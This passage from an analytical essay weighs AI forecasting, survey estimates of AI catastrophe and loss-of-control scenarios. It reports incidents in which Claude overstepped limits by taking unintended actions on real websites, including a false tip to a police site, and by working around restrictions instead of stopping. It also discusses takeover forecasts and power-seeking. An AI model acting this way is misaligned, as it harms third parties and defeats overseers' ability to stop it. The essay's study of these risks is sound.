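General AI can arrive only once and has not arrived yet, so no forecast of its arrival has been confirmed. Forecasters can't check their accuracy over many cases, as weather forecasters can. The RAND review calls the field of AI forecasting immature for this reason, and because single teams build the influential forecasting models and hardly anyone tries to reproduce their results. It adds that no evidence shows whether AI researchers' or superforecasters' judgement deserves more weight. It rates the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, but any particular date as a weak one.

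In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve showed no correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't help us choose between those views. The combined forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a formula that extended current trends. This favours extrapolation over intuition, at least for a few years ahead. However, many of the questions were about things that change slowly, and extending a trend doesn't tell us which point on it corresponds to general AI.

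AI forecasters have no more of a record on general AI than people do, because they earned their scores on events that have already happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own test. Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who was much closer, had expected one or two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

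Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about how fast chips were improving became a target that the industry planned around. If investors believe that general AI is five years away, they pay for data centres that may bring it closer. A forecast that came true in this way would be weak evidence of the forecaster's insight.

Waiting to see what happens may do little to show which forecasters understand AI better. In the 2022 tournament, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, while the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' probability for the outcome will have been higher by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which is almost no evidence that they understood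 the question better.

The same calculation works for 2036. The expert panel's answers imply about a 15% chance of general AI by then, and the AI safety leaders' answers imply about 65%. If general AI arrives by 2036, that outcome will have been about 4.3 times as likely under the safety leaders' forecast as under the panel's. If it doesn't, that outcome will have been about 2.4 times as likely under the panel's forecast. Someone who started out thinking the safety leaders were three times as likely to be right as the panel could then still reasonably prefer the safety leaders.

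## Whether dangerous AI requires general AI

People who doubt that general AI will arrive by 2036 often conclude that dangerous AI won't either. According to Hadshar, one team in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest on threats to humanity, argued that an AI catastrophe on the scale in question "would likely only occur if we have AGI", and that many experts doubt current methods will lead to AGI. This conclusion follows only if AI short of AGI can't do the same damage.

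The chance of a catastrophe by 2036 has two parts:

chance = *g* × *c* + (1 − *g*) × *n*

Here *g* is the chance of general AI by 2036, *c* is the chance of a catastrophe by then if it arrives, and *n* is the chance of one if it doesn't. A sceptic who puts *g* at 5% limits the first part to at most 5%, but doesn't limit *n*. If, for illustration, *c* is 10% and *n* is 2%, the total is 2.4%, and about four fifths of it comes from AI that is not general.

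### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. AI agents can also do great harm by making mistakes.

Misuse requires the least generality, because a person supplies the goal and the judgement while the AI supplies a skill the person lacks. An AI that can't run a shop may still be very good at finding faults in software. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the best agents can already discover and exploit such faults in real programs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that most of the security professionals it surveyed expect AI to make attacks faster, more numerous and easier to carry out, rather than invent wholly new ones.

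Companies already restrict some models for this reason. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. These restrictions are evidence that the company takes misuse seriously, but not that a catastrophe would follow without them. Someone with expert advice on biology would still need materials, equipment and practice. Defenders can also use the same AI to repair software before anyone attacks it.

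Unreliable agents are dangerous when people let them do things they do badly, so a lack of general ability can make this danger worse. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

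The same mistakes would matter far more if the agents ran a power grid. People can usually stop an agent once they notice its mistakes, though this is harder if thousands of organisations rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once. In most of the cases Anthropic reported, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so the incidents are also weak evidence about loss of control.

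Of these dangers, a permanent loss of control would require the most capable AI. The system would have to stay in control while people tried to regain it, which requires planning, dealing with people and responding to whatever they try next. Those abilities are broad, but they don't include everything in the expert panel's definition of general AI. An AI could outclass people at hacking, strategy and AI research and still be poor at psychotherapy and running a school.

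Temporary loss of control requires much less capability. In 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a student, spread through thousands of computers far faster than he had intended, although it had no intelligence. Administrators got rid of it within days. The security professionals were divided on whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations. Almost half said it would depend entirely on how the system was set up, and about a quarter were not confident.

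General AI might also arrive without causing a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### Estimates of catastrophe and their time limits

The best-known estimate comes from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. But respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and the question was about the long run.

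More recent surveys cover different events and dates. The February 2026 poll of AI safety leaders covered human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the expert panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold in its late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The estimates below are medians, except the one from Saeri, Graham and colleagues, which is a mean.

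| Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | No limit | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
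| Panel experts, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Experts on AI risks (Saeri and colleagues) | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

The last estimate and the panel's 0.08% are for very different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ten percent of people is about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is not unusual, since cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, and that the thresholds for different kinds may not be equally severe.

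The panel's answers suggest that the sceptics' unstated premise, that dangerous AI requires general AI, is roughly right for the largest catastrophes and wrong for smaller ones. In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert gave about a 1 in 1,250 chance of mass death by 2030. But the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if so, even odds that it would happen by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035, roughly twice the chance the panel's answers imply for general AI by the end of 2036. So even if general AI were certain to cause such an event, about half of that risk would have to come from systems short of general AI. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

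### From a century to a decade

The panel's estimates also show why a figure for the century can't be used as a figure for the decade. The estimate for 2100 is 25 times the estimate for 2030 in the slow scenario and ten times in the rapid scenario.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains how such risks add up. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. If *H* is the sum of these rates over a period, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is

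1 − e^(−*H*)

The safety leaders' estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 could mean a chance of about 4% or about 16% in the next ten years, depending on how the danger is spread over time. The estimate corresponds to an *H* of 0.288, which gives a 3.8% chance in the next ten years if it is spread evenly over 74 years. Suppose instead that general AI is almost certain to arrive by 2100, and brings a 25% chance of catastrophe soon after it does, whatever the date. The leaders' timelines imply about a 65% chance of general AI by the end of 2036, so the chance of catastrophe by then would be about 16%.

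*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a reason to expect the century's risk to be spread unevenly. It counts part of the danger per step in AI's abilities rather than per year, because each stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. A decade of fast progress would then carry more of the risk than a decade of slow progress.

The researchers' 5% has to be multiplied by the chance that HLMI exists by the end of 2036. If that chance is 30%, and the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives, the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it by then is at most about 1.5%. The figure would be lower if the harm took years to unfold. The calculation leaves out misuse and accidents involving less capable AI.

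Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction eight times as high as superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar chances (87% and 75%, respectively) that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. This is thin evidence because so few AI experts answered. Among the safety leaders, however, the link between expecting AGI sooner and seeing more danger was also weak, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected date and the risk.

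Some researchers at the leading companies give much higher figures for the near future. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, sees a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% but no time period, so his figure can't be compared with theirs. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These people chose to speak out, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. A forecast like Williams's makes sense only if one expects AI to become far more capable than people almost immediately.

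Surveys that don't collect probability estimates are harder to interpret. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could take that position because they see a 2% chance of catastrophe, or because they worry about job losses. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers about what worried them most, and concludes that existential threat was not the main concern. But a researcher can worry more about misinformation, which is already here, and still think extinction has a 5% chance.

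### Whether a 1% chance is enough

Some people argue for serious preparation now even if general AI is unlikely. They say that nothing known rules it out, that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. They conclude that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within a few years, and that this chance is enough to justify a large effort if humanity might not survive the technology.

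The 1% is only the chance that the technology is built. Multiplying it by the researchers' 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes gives a 0.05% chance of disaster, or 1 in 2,000. If the disaster were the death of all eight billion people, a 1 in 2,000 chance would still mean four million deaths on average.

Sceptics reply that a 1% forecast needs evidence that this decade is different, because the chance in almost every past decade was far lower. Progress in language models counts as evidence only if they lead towards general AI. Sceptics point to Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do. The design was a great advance, but engineers took another century to build a general-purpose electronic computer. Sceptics also complain that nobody can refute a 2% forecast, since a decade without general AI is what the forecaster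 thought most likely.

That complaint applies equally to a forecast of 1 in 50,000. Lovelace's example also supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because a 99% chance of hitting an obstacle still leaves a 1% chance of avoiding one. A 25% chance of general AI over the next hundred years, spread evenly, is about 2.5% per decade. Dividing that by five because present methods look unpromising gives 0.5%. The proofs and research agents of 2026 make a much lower estimate hard to justify.

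The sceptics' better argument is that preparation may not help. Engineers can't test safety measures on a machine that doesn't exist, and lawmakers can't write sensible rules for an unknown design. Companies and governments already spend money on the problem, so spending more may achieve little. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' concern that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

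*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the danger shouldn't be dismissed as far-fetched, because viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The comparison is fair, but it also supports the sceptics, since people who couldn't conceive of viruses could hardly have prepared for them. The case for preparation is stronger when the preparation also reduces existing dangers. Repairing software, limiting what agents can access and letting outsiders test new models would help against misuse and accidents even if general AI never came. The value of research that helps with only one imagined design of superintelligence depends much more on whether the 1% is right.

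Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks general AI is unlikely this decade, and he sees this as a reason to favour work that pays off later, such as finding ways to increase human intelligence so that a future generation has a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. By his 2023 estimates, a twenty-year project has at most a roughly 20% chance of coming too late. If Christiano's forecast is right, the same project would be almost worthless. Someone who accepts the panel's figure of about 15% by 2036 has reason to support both long-term work and protection against an early arrival, because the protection can't wait and a twenty-year project has to start now to be ready by 2046.
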